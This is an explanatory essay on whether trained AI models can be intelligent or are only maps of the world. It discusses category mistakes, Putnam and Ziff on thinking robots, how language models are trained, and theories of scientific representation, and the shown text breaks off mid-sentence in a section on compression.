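# Whether AI models can be intelligent or are only maps of the world: the type-error argument and its critics

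## The argument and the background it needs

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a trained AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can no more be intelligent than a road atlas can. An atlas can be accurate or out of date, detailed or sparse, but it is neither clever nor stupid. The driver who reads it gets the credit for finding the way and the blame for missing a turning. On this view, a model may be a very detailed record of how people write about the world, but only the person who consults it can understand anything. Opponents think the comparison fails, mostly because a model does things with its contents that no atlas does.

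Programmers would call the alleged mistake a type error, which occurs when code applies an operation to data of the wrong kind, as when it tries to take the square root of a surname. Philosophers call it a category mistake, as in "the number two is green". The question has also circulated outside the journals. A Substack post of 31 December 2023 was titled *Type error in AI?*, followed by "Can models be intelligent or are they the same thing as maps?"

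### The argument in three steps

The type-error argument runs as follows.

1. A trained model is a representation: it stands for something else, and can do so accurately or inaccurately, as a map does.
2. Representations are not the kind of thing that understands. Their users are.
3. So "this model is intelligent" is a mistake of kind, and better performance cannot repair it.

Step 2 is about understanding and step 3 is about intelligence, so a defender has to add that nothing is intelligent without understanding something. That is plausible, though anyone who calls a chess program intelligent will reject it. The bigger worry is that step 2 can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, being a representation is not enough to give a thing understanding. Almost everyone can accept that, but step 3 does not follow from it, because a trained model could be a representation and also something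 more. Step 3 follows only if step 2 means that no representation can also use representations. The example of atlases alone cannot establish this, because other representations might use representations even though atlases do not.

Fenoglio (2026), a computer scientist at University College London, makes the clearest recent case that people are making a mistake of this sort. In *Asymmetric Communication*, he argues that talk of general intelligence, agency or sentience in language models rests on "a single category mistake", in which people take properties that exist only within human communication and attribute them to the machine. He extends the charge to researchers who think today's models fall short. Yann LeCun wants AI systems that learn to predict what they observe, and Ben Goertzel wants explicit symbolic descriptions of the world joined to neural networks. Both assume that a richer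 internal picture of the world brings a machine closer to intelligence. Fenoglio considers this assumption the error, because a richer picture only gives people something more elaborate to interpret. He argues that misattribution matters more as models become more capable, but that the mistake keeps the same structure.

Fenoglio's reason for step 3 is that meaning depends on a practice in which people hold each other to what they say, ask for reasons and impose consequences, and that a model has no position in this practice. The atlas comparison suggests a different reason, that an atlas does nothing. A model that planned routes and drove a car would overcome that objection but not Fenoglio's, and he acknowledges that no behaviour could meet his standard. He also leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems the position they now lack, so even his version of step 3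 stops short of "never" and rules out only that a model could become intelligent by becoming more capable.

Fenoglio borrows the slogan "the map is not the territory" from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer of the 1930s, who used it to warn that people confuse their descriptions of things with the things themselves. The type-error argument is about a different confusion, between the map and the person reading it.

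### How "not intelligent" differs from "not intelligent yet"

A more ordinary complaint about AI models is that they are not intelligent yet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how far they fall short. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult, divides that into ten abilities worth ten points each, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from researchers at Google, also aims to measure how far AI systems are from the full range of human cognitive abilities.

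On this approach, a score of 57 per cent is a middling result on a valid test of intelligence, and a later model may do better. Someone who accepts the type-error argument thinks no such test exists for models. They can accept every score as a fact about a model's output and still say that scoring its intelligence makes as much sense as finding the number two to be 57 per cent green. Better models would therefore answer the complaint about low scores but are irrelevant to the type-error argument, which makes that argument both interesting and hard to test.

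### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an automatic procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

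The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may start out with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier.

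At the end of this process comes a probability for every token that could come next. The last layer gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and a standard formula converts the scores to probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.88 at 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Separate software then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds this token to the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. With sampling, the same weights can produce many different replies to one question.

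Training starts with pre-training on text. The model gets billions or trillions of examples, and the procedure penalises it according to the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Adjusting the weights to shrink this penalty, over weeks or months, produces a base model, which takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token. The atlas comparison fits this stage best, since people wrote most of the text and the procedure rewards the model for matching it.

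Later training fits the comparison less well. Developers first train the base model on examples of instructions with good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another variant, the reward depends on whether the output is correct, for instance whether code works or a sum is right. The model is then rewarded for the result, however it reached it, and doesn't have to match a given text. Developers also use reward to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most in mathematics, coding and science. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that all this training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The resulting model is therefore not a neutral record of the internet with good manners added.

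A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, so a chatbot does not learn from a conversation by changing them. It has the text of the conversation so far, up to some limit, and the product around it may keep notes and insert them into later conversations. A model is therefore different from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

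Some of that software lets a model act. If the output has a certain form, the surrounding program treats it as a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run some code. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This loop can repeat many times with little human involvement. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In such a loop, the predictor serves as a policy, a function from what has come so far to probabilities for what to do next. The arithmetic inside the network is the same as before. One of the main disagreements between defenders and critics of the type-error argument is whether this new role changes what the predictor is or only how people use it.

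### Intelligence, understanding and agents

The argument depends on three words, none of which has an agreed definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions of intelligence alone, found considerable overlap, and condensed it into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is adequate as a working definition, but it settles part of the question in advance. If only agents can be intelligent, an atlas can't be, and neither can a model unless it is an agent or part of one. Other definitions in the collection don't require an agent. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, and the psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. The matter is still open, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) treats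 the agent-based view as the fourth of its candidate definitions.

Understanding is even harder to define. In a modest sense, close to what Lin calls functional understanding, it is the capacity to use information appropriately across different tasks. Lin thinks that current models have a good deal of this in limited domains but lack the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Keller and Eisenmann draw a further distinction, taken from the psychologist Huili Chen and her co-authors. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands something if it performs well enough. Model-based accounts also require satisfactory internal representations, so a machine can meet the first standard and fail the second. Model-based accounts are awkward for the type-error argument because they treat a good inner map as part of understanding. However, the argument depends on AI models being maps,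 which is different from containing them.

Using a map and making one are different abilities. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that hold the same correct map of six places and search it in the same way. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never considered. Each then receives a full set of reports about a different network, covering all fifteen possible connections. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old one. Their answers to questions about the first network, however hard, would not have revealed this difference. Wu concludes that using a map well is a real cognitive achievement but does not by itself show an ability to make one. A model that cannot make maps may therefore still understand something, though even brilliant map use would not show that it can do everything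 a clever person can.

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on goals and information about its surroundings. Engineers freely apply the word to language models that use tools in a loop, as does the *International AI Safety Report*. Fenoglio objects that people set these systems' objectives, limits and stopping conditions, so the agency is human agency exercised indirectly. But a taxi driver also gets the destination from someone else, and we still consider the driver an agent. Fenoglio would probably answer that the driver is accountable for the driving. If so, the argument depends mainly on accountability and much less on where the goals came from.

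### Where each step comes under test

Step 3 comes first because it helps to know what a category mistake is, and how it differs from a plain falsehood, before accepting the charge that people are making one. Step 1 comes next, on whether a trained model is a representation at all and, if so, what it represents.

Step 2 needs the most argument. Testing it means asking what an agent has that a map lacks. It also involves experiments, in which researchers have looked inside language models for maps of the world and checked whether the models use them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of models with libraries bears on this step too, as do the claims that any meaning in a model's output comes from people and that a simulated thinker does not think.

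The next problem is that the word "model" is ambiguous throughout steps 1 to 3. It might refer to the weights, the running program, the character that appears in the conversation or the whole system with its tools, and something true of one may be false of another. The last point to test is the claim at the end of step 3 that performance cannot repair the mistake, which depends on whether performance can ever count as evidence of intelligence.

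## What a category mistake is

### Ryle's visitor

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In his best-known example, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these places work together, and the visitor's mistake is to expect it to be another such place.

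Ryle thought that philosophers since Descartes had made the same mistake about minds. They saw people talk, calculate and joke, and looked for a mind as a further thing that caused this behaviour. He expected people to stop asking how mind and body interact once they saw the mistake.

Ofra Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes much of this hope to Bertrand Russell's influence. Russell was troubled by the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. His solution was to treat as meaningless any claim that a set is, or is not, a member of itself, so that the paradox can't be stated. Ryle wanted to use the same method on a much wider range of puzzles.

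Ryle's examples may not all be of the same kind. "Saturday is in bed", from his earlier work, sounds absurd at once, while the visitor's question sounds sensible until someone explains how universities work. "This model is intelligent" resembles the visitor's question, since most people hear nothing odd in it. A critic who calls this sentence a category mistake therefore has to explain what is wrong with it and can't rely on how it sounds.

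### What is wrong with "the number two is green"

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake. A typical dictionary defines it as the error of attributing to something a quality that only things of another category can properly have. If "properly" means "truly", this definition is too broad. Only odd numbers can truly be odd, so "two is odd" would count as a category mistake, when it is merely false. Philosophers therefore mostly work from clear examples and ask what makes them peculiar.

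One sign of a category mistake is that its denial sounds odd too. "2 + 2 = 5" is false and its denial is true, but "the number two isn't green" is about as odd as "the number two is green". But "this model isn't intelligent" sounds quite normal, and critics of AI often say it. They might mean it in the way someone could say "the number two isn't green, because numbers have no colour at all", but most people who say it seem to be rating the model's intelligence as low.

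Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his theory, "admire" requires an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. One difficulty is that Hebrew has a special verb for picking grapes, and using it for dates is a category mistake, so Hebrew grammar would need a rule about what counts as a grape. Another is that "John said that the number two is green" is grammatical, whereas "John said that rides boy the on" is not. "John said that the model is intelligent" is also grammatical, so any mistake in calling a model intelligent does not seem to be one of grammar.

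A more popular view is that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. This would give the type-error argument its strongest form. If "this model is intelligent" has no meaning, no test result could support it, and better models would make no difference. But then people who say "this model isn't intelligent" are also saying something meaningless.

The view also has trouble with sentences whose subject can refer to different things in different situations. Magidor points out that "the thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker has a pen in mind, and that it doesn't lose its meaning when the speaker starts thinking about the number two. Similarly, someone playing chess online might say "my opponent is intelligent" without knowing whether the opponent is a person or a program. They already know what they mean, and learning which it is doesn't change that meaning. The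 American philosopher W. V. Quine dismissed the whole view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

Other philosophers accept that category mistakes are meaningful but hold that they are neither true nor false. This conflicts with two principles that look hard to give up:

- The claim that *p* is true if and only if *p*.
- The claim that *p* is false if and only if not *p*.

Suppose the claim that two is green is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, the principle about truth implies that two is not green. Since it isn't false, the principle about falsity implies that it is not the case that two is not green. These conclusions contradict each other. Some philosophers reject the principles anyway, because of sentences such as "this sentence is false", so the objection isn't decisive. If they are right, and if "this model is intelligent" is a category mistake, then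 the model is neither truly intelligent nor truly unintelligent, and there is no fact either way for researchers to find evidence of.

Another possibility is that category mistakes are simply false, and sound odd because they are too obviously false to be worth saying. But "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and doesn't sound odd in the same way. This theory would also do little to help a defender of the type-error argument, because it would make "this model is intelligent" an ordinary falsehood, and not an obvious one, given how many informed people believe it.

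### Category mistakes as false presuppositions

Magidor argues more specifically that category mistakes are sentences that take something false for granted. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and so does "George didn't stop smoking". Similarly, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. This explains why denying that the number two is green is as odd as asserting it, and why "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds much better, since the if-clause states the presupposition.

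The type-error argument depends heavily on how general such presuppositions are. Magidor thinks "green" presupposes only something with a colour, not a particular type of thing such as a concrete object. Magidor's example is a philosopher who says that afterimages, the patches people see after looking at a bright light, have colours too, and that "this afterimage, for example, is green". Nothing is wrong with the sentence, although an afterimage isn't a concrete object. Mathematicians can similarly tell an audience that polynomials, as well as numbers, can be prime.

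A similar conversation about software might go: "Animals aren't the only things that solve problems well or badly. Programs do too, and this one is intelligent." A listener may disagree, but the last remark is no stranger than the one about the afterimage. So the word "intelligent" probably doesn't presuppose that its subject is an organism, or that it isn't a representation. More plausibly, it presupposes that its subject can think well or badly. Anyone who denies that a model can do this needs an argument about models, because the meaning of the word doesn't settle the question.

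Some apparent category mistakes rest on presuppositions that evidence can correct. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake to people who assume that all priests are men. Once they learn that some churches ordain women, they can treat it as an ordinary claim that might be true. Other presuppositions cannot be corrected this way, and no experiment will show that the number two has a colour. The dispute about AI models is largely about whether calling them intelligent is more like saying that a priest is pregnant or that the number two has a colour.

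A drawback of the presupposition view is that it makes category mistakes less special. "The king of France is bald" also takes something false for granted, but it is not a category mistake. If calling a model intelligent is wrong in the same way, people who do so have a false belief about models, perhaps an important one, but this is a much more ordinary mistake than the phrase "type error" suggests.

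### The earlier dispute over machines

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued over whether machines are the kind of thing that can think. In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students in 1933–34, Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. His remark fit ordinary usage. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that an American dictionary of 1958 still described machines as unintelligent in one of its definitions.

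The philosopher Wolfe Mays doubted that this settled much. In *Can machines think* (1952), he called the difficulty "a puzzle of our own making", because people define machines as lacking thought and then balk at the idea that machines think. If the definition is the only obstacle, an engineer can avoid it by calling the device something other than a machine.

In 1950 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He had already seen the meaning of "computer" change. In his 1936 work the word meant a person who calculates, but by 1950 he had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. Rapaport thinks most people no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms, although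 they still disagree about whether any machine does.

A change in usage is weak evidence that machines think, because a word can acquire a looser sense. People call their phones smart without thinking they are intelligent. A critic could reasonably say that "intelligent" now has a loose sense that fits chatbots and a strict one that doesn't. But the critic would then have to say what the strict sense requires, because speakers no longer take the word to exclude machines by definition.

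The American philosopher Paul Ziff defended the exclusion in "The Feelings of Robots", a paper in the 1958–59 volume of *Analysis*. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), an essay by Douglas Long, sets out Ziff's reasoning. Only living creatures can literally have feelings, and robots are mechanisms, not living creatures, so "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction. Ziff extended this to thought, arguing that a robot may calculate but will not literally reason. Okamoto (2018) observes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* that none of this depends on a particular technology. The argument would apply to a language model as much as to a vacuum-tube machine.

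Ziff also argued that a robot does whatever its maker decides. An engineer could build one that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, so its behaviour is evidence about the engineer's mind, not the robot's. This is a different kind of argument because it depends on how robots work, and it could fail for a robot that works differently. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart replied to Ziff in the same volume, in the two-page *Professor Ziff on robots*.

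Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, discussed the issue at much greater length in *Robots* (1964). He imagines a robot called Oscar that follows the same psychological laws as a human being, and asks whether Oscar is conscious, using the word to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings. He then considers an argument that Ziff had put to him in conversation. If something in the garden looks and grows like a flower but turns out to be full of gears, people call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant. On this argument, structure decides whether something is alive, and Oscar has the structure of a machine.

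Putnam replies that it is natural to judge plants by their structure because they do very little, but that behaviour and its organisation matter more for animals and people. He asks the reader to compare two robots with the same psychology and programming, one made of hardware and the other of something like protoplasm. On Ziff's account, English might require people to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam finds it hard to believe that the word "alive" requires this. He adds that if a thinking robot were a contradiction, like a married bachelor, nobody could imagine one, yet readers of science fiction easily imagine thinking robots.

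The comparison of the two robots is a better argument than the appeal to science fiction. Fiction also contains happy numbers and forgiving trees, and readers follow those stories without concluding that numbers have moods. So science fiction shows at most that sentences about thinking robots mean something. That is evidence against the view that these sentences are nonsense, but they could still be category mistakes of some other sort.

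Putnam also answers an earlier form of the atlas comparison, which holds that a robot "plays" behaviour as a gramophone record plays music, and that anyone who laughs at its joke is enjoying the programmer's wit. That may be true of a robot whose brain is a library of prepared routines. But if a robot starts out helpless, grows up among people and eventually makes up a joke, the programmer invented a system that could produce new jokes, not the joke itself. Putnam adds that such arguments rely on robots being artefacts whose makers determined what they do. If people discovered that superintelligent creators had designed them and foreseen their every remark, the same reasoning would show that people aren't conscious either.

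Putnam himself concluded that the question about Oscar "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". In his view, people have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community, and until they do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He favored treating them as members. Fenoglio's view of language models is closer to Putnam's than it first appears, since he too makes the answer depend on having a place in a human practice, and allows that institutions might one day provide one. If Putnam's conclusion also holds for intelligence, it is premature to call a model either intelligent or unintelligent.

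Oscar shares our psychology, but a language model may not. Putnam's case shows that being a machine doesn't rule out having a mind, but the model might lack something else that matters. Long, who defends Ziff's conclusion, suggests that an animal's behaviour expresses needs and interests of its own, whereas a machine's purposes are those of its makers. This is a better argument than Ziff's appeal to the meaning of words because Long specifies what is missing, and people can investigate whether a machine could come to have interests of its own.

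### Why Ryle is an awkward ally

The type-error argument uses Ryle's term, but Ryle's own account of intelligence gives it little support. He held that acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain way, not doing two things, thinking and then acting. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering what to do, he argued, that considering could itself be intelligent or stupid, so it would need an earlier act of considering to guide it, and so on in an infinite regress. When a clown trips on purpose, the audience admires the skill in the tripping itself, not a separate mental act behind it.

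A critic may therefore be the one making the visitor's mistake if they agree that a model explains a proof well but insist that there is no understanding behind the explanation. Ryle would ask what else the critic expected to find after seeing everything the model can do.

Ryle thought that a performer could produce a correct output without intelligence. A parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated the premises, and nobody would credit it with logic. To judge whether a performance was intelligent, he recommended looking at what else the performer can do rather than looking for a hidden cause. He also held that intelligent practice differs from habit because the performer keeps learning from each attempt. Critics of language models could cite this difference, because a model's weights stay fixed after training, although the model can adjust to what came earlier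 in a conversation. But this objection concerns what current models can do, and it would not apply to a system that kept learning.

Putnam saw that if knowing something is a complex disposition to say and do the right things, as Ryle held, then a robot can know anything a person can. He rejected Ryle's account because what people do with their knowledge depends on their other mental states, such as what they want and whether they are confused, so no list of behaviour can replace the mental terms. A defender of the type-error argument may want to reject the account for the same reason. But Putnam's alternative defines mental states by their relations to one another and to behaviour, and he saw no reason why a robot couldn't have internal states related in this way.

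### The charge against language models

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin applies Ryle's term to language models. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024), Lin warns researchers against using language models in place of human participants and describes six fallacies that make the idea tempting. One is treating token prediction as human intelligence. Lin concludes that to confuse "models of the mind for the mind itself" would be a category mistake.

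The reasons are that a model's tokens don't refer to anything in the world and that the model doesn't intend to communicate anything. Lin gives the example of asking a chatbot to complete "Mao Zedong was...". The user gets a likely continuation, not an opinion. Without later training on human preferences, a model trained only on English text would probably be more negative about Mao, while one trained only on simplified Chinese might be more positive.

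Most theories of category mistakes fit Lin's argument badly. Lin can't mean that it is nonsense to call a model intelligent, because in the same passage Lin credits language models with an "ungrounded intelligence" that differs from the biological kind. Lin also cites failures on reworded psychological tests, which would be irrelevant if the word "intelligent" could not apply. Lin further argues that replicating human cognition in full is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required would outgrow any feasible computer. That argument would be unnecessary if the idea were a category mistake.

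The presupposition view fits Lin's charge best. On this reading, Lin thinks that people who credit a model with opinions or a mind falsely assume that its words refer to things and that it means something by them. Both points are debatable, and whether a system's words refer to things may depend on how it connects to the world. So Lin's charge is a claim about what language models lack, and it depends on the evidence for that claim.

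Lin's wording also describes a different confusion, between a model and the thing it models. Someone can call GPT-5 intelligent without thinking it is a human mind or a copy of one. Lin advises checking results from language models against data from real people. That advice would be sound even if the models were highly intelligent, provided their intelligence differed from ours.

### When the charge is more than disbelief

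A critic can easily turn "I don't believe that models are intelligent" into "models aren't the kind of thing that could be intelligent". The second version adds something only if the critic can say what a thing needs before the word "intelligent" can apply to it at all. Requiring that it be able to think doesn't help, because people disagree about whether models can think. Requiring that it be alive is at least a separate requirement, and so is Fenoglio's, that it must have a position in a human practice.

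The requirement also needs support from cases that don't involve AI. People accept that numbers have no colour, regardless of their views on machines. A requirement that appeals mainly because it excludes machines only restates the critic's disbelief. Putnam's pair of robots is a good test. A requirement that separates the two robots by the softness of their parts looks arbitrary, and one based on their needs or their place among other speakers would have to treat them alike.

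If a model is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent, it is also the wrong kind of thing to be stupid, less intelligent than a child, or cleverer than last year's version. Critics who say this but also cite a chatbot's silly mistakes as proof that it isn't intelligent are judging it on a scale they say doesn't apply. They can argue both that models score badly and that scoring them makes no sense, but the mistakes support only the first claim.

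Finally, the critic has to show that models fail the requirement and would still fail it with any amount of training or extra equipment. Fenoglio's answer is that nothing a model does could give it a position in the practice. The atlas version of the argument instead requires an intelligent thing to use representations, not merely be one. Drivers meet that requirement and atlases don't, as expected. To class a trained model with atlases, a critic first has to show that the model is a representation and say what it represents.

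## Whether a trained model is a representation

Scientists usually use the word "model" for something that people study to learn about something else, such as a toy aeroplane in a wind tunnel, a climate simulation or a street map. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function whose settings an automatic procedure has fitted to data. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) explains this difference because its student readers will meet the word in both science and machine learning.

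One thing can be a model in both senses, as a fitted function and as a representation. For example, a doctor can use a straight line fitted to the heights and weights of a thousand people to represent how weight varies with height. But someone can also fit a function without using it to represent anything.

This exposes the type-error argument to the charge that it equivocates on the word "model". A language model is a fitted function, and maps and climate simulations stand for things, but calling them all "models" doesn't show that a language model stands for anything. The name "language model" doesn't support the argument either. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), the name reflects what researchers wanted these programs to model, not what the programs are.

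A defender can answer that the argument never depended on the name "model". A fitted function is fitted to something, and that may be enough to make it a representation of that thing. This depends on what makes something a representation.

### Why resemblance isn't enough

Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and didn't mean to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the trail doesn't represent him, however good the likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, adds that resemblance is symmetrical while representation usually isn't. A photograph of a cracked aeroplane wing represents the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph.

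The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore included the user in his account of representation. In his view, agents intend to use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and they specify which similarities matter. This also explains how a model can misrepresent the world and still be a representation of it, since the user may propose a similarity that doesn't exist.

Frigg and Nguyen's own account is more detailed. One of their examples is the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a system of tanks and pipes that models an economy with flowing water. It does so only under an interpretation, which pairs water with money at so much currency per litre. On their account, a model represents a target if it meets four conditions:

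- It denotes the target, as the machine might denote the economy of a particular country.
- It exemplifies certain properties, which means that it has them, under the interpretation, and draws attention to them.
- It comes with a key that translates these properties into ones the target might have, as the key to the London Tube map turns colours into train lines.
- It imputes at least one of the translated properties to the target.

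A language model can meet a standard of this kind if a linguist uses it to represent a language. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models* that language models can serve as scientific models of public languages, such as English, once researchers work out how to interpret their inner workings for that purpose. By contrast, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) conclude in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* that today's language models explain hardly anything about language. But someone who has the same model draft a cover letter isn't using it to represent English or anything else. On Giere's account, whether the model is a representation depends on who is using it and for what, so step 1 is true of some uses of a language model and false of others.

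The user-based account has a worse consequence for the type-error argument. If a user's purpose makes something a representation, step 2 is plausible only on its weaker reading, which allows a representation to be something more as well. Fruit flies are alive even though geneticists use them as models of other animals. A police officer who retraces a missing person's last walk for a televised appeal represents that person and can still think while doing so.

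### Whether a fitted function represents anything by itself

So the defender needs a fitted function to represent something whether or not anyone uses it that way. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, comes closest to providing this. If a network takes in athletes' heights and weights and outputs their points per game, its inputs and outputs stand for measurable things, and Duede thinks this is enough for the network as a whole to represent a target. But the numbers stand for heights because people interpret them as heights.

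Duede is more sceptical about what lies between input and output. In a simple linear model, each number has a meaning, such as how many extra points go with an extra centimetre. Duede finds no good reason to believe that a neural network's units and weights generally correspond to parts of the target in this way, and compares networks to highly idealised models. One such model represents a flowing liquid on a flat grid, with time moving in steps. It gets the large-scale flow right, though real liquids contain no grid. Sullivan takes a similar view in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, calling the networks that scientists use highly idealised toy models.

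Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, replies that scientists decide what the parts of a toy model stand for and reason from those parts to the world, but don't do this with most networks. They run a general-purpose network and read off its prediction. Kieval therefore denies that such networks are scientific representations on user-based accounts, but accepts that their predictions are. The exceptions are networks whose designers built in knowledge of the subject, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its estimated distances between amino acids must obey the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined.

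If Kieval is right, a general-purpose network is less like a map than like something that produces maps. Kieval also remarks that the network itself, not the human inquirer, uses the representations it learns in training. Taken literally, this would contradict the type-error argument, on which the user must be something outside the model. But it may only mean that later layers process what earlier layers have produced, and a defender of the argument can reasonably doubt that this counts as use in the sense that a driver uses an atlas.

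### What a language model would be a map of

Even if we grant the defender that fit is enough to make a trained model a map, it must still be a map of something. One way to find out what it maps is to ask what would count as a mistake. If most writing about the brain repeated the myth that people use only ten per cent of it, a perfect map of that writing would give the myth a high probability, while a perfect map of the brain would give it zero. A perfect map of the writers would distinguish those who believe the myth from those who are joking.

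By this test, a base model is a map of text, because pre-training penalises it only for failing to match text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses the examples of Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon and Frodo's return to the Shire. For a base model, both concern which words tend to follow which, although the first is a fact about the Moon and the second is a fact about Tolkien's novels.

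Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, thinks that a map of text is also a map of language. He relies on the linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. The conclusion is hard to avoid if we accept that definition, but word frequencies in text reflect more than language. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* gives the example of "New York", which is a more common phrase than "Dayton" largely because New York has more people, a fact about America rather than English. The paper describes language models as modelling the world through human experience as texts record it.

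Some critics think this indirectness is fatal. The web developer Bjarnason, in *Knowledge tech that's subtly wrong is more dangerous*, argues that text is already an inaccurate model of reality, so a model of text can't lead to great scientific discoveries. The first half is true, but indirect evidence doesn't change what a map is about. A cartographer who never leaves Lisbon and draws the coast of Africa from sailors' reports has drawn a map of Africa, not of the reports. If a bay is missing, the map is wrong, even if no sailor mentioned the bay. The cartographer can also correct some of the sailors' errors by comparing reports, as long as the sailors didn't all make the same ones.

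*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) puts this idea mathematically. It treats each sentence *m* as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on what the members of a society have sensed and done:

*m* ~ *q*(*m* | everything the society's members have sensed and done)

Pre-training fits a model to *p*(*m*), the overall distribution of sentences that results. According to the proposal, a model that does this well has implicitly modelled the process behind the sentences, including people's contact with the world. This is possible but not guaranteed, because different processes can produce the same text. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular language model has an internal map of anything besides text.

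Training text is also becoming harder to describe as a record of human experience. In *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, Nissim (2026) examines Italian language models whose developers used translated and model-generated text, and asks whether they are models of Italian at all. A model trained partly on such text may still represent the world well, but it would not simply be a record of what people have said about it.

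### The blurry JPEG

The best-known version of step 1 comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He begins with a German construction company whose photocopier altered a floor plan in 2013. The three rooms on the plan had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save space, the copier had stored one image for regions that looked alike and reused it.

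This is lossy compression, which permanently discards some information and restores only an approximation. JPEG, the common format for photographs, works this way. Lossless compression restores the original exactly, and people use it for text and programs, where one wrong character can matter. Chiang suggests thinking of ChatGPT as a lossy copy of all the text on the web. Its false statements are then like the wrong room labels, plausible and detectable only by checking the original. He also thinks the loss makes the program look clever, because it paraphrases like a student who has understood the material. If it quoted web pages word for word, people would take it for a search engine.

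Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* how a predictor can be used to compress text. Two people have copies of the same predictor, and one wants to send the other the text "AIXI" in as few binary digits (bits) as possible. The sender starts with the numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a slice as wide as its probability. The predictor gives "A" a probability of 0.45, so its slice runs from 0 to 0.45. The sender then divides that slice among the possible second letters in the same way. "I" has a probability of 0.6 after "A", and its slice runs from 0.09 to 0.36. After repeating this for the remaining letters, the sender transmits a binary number inside the final slice, which takes seven bits here. The receiver runs the same predictor, sees which slices the number falls in, and recovers the text exactly.

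A probable text leaves a wide slice, and a short number is enough to pick it out. Ignoring rounding, the number of bits is

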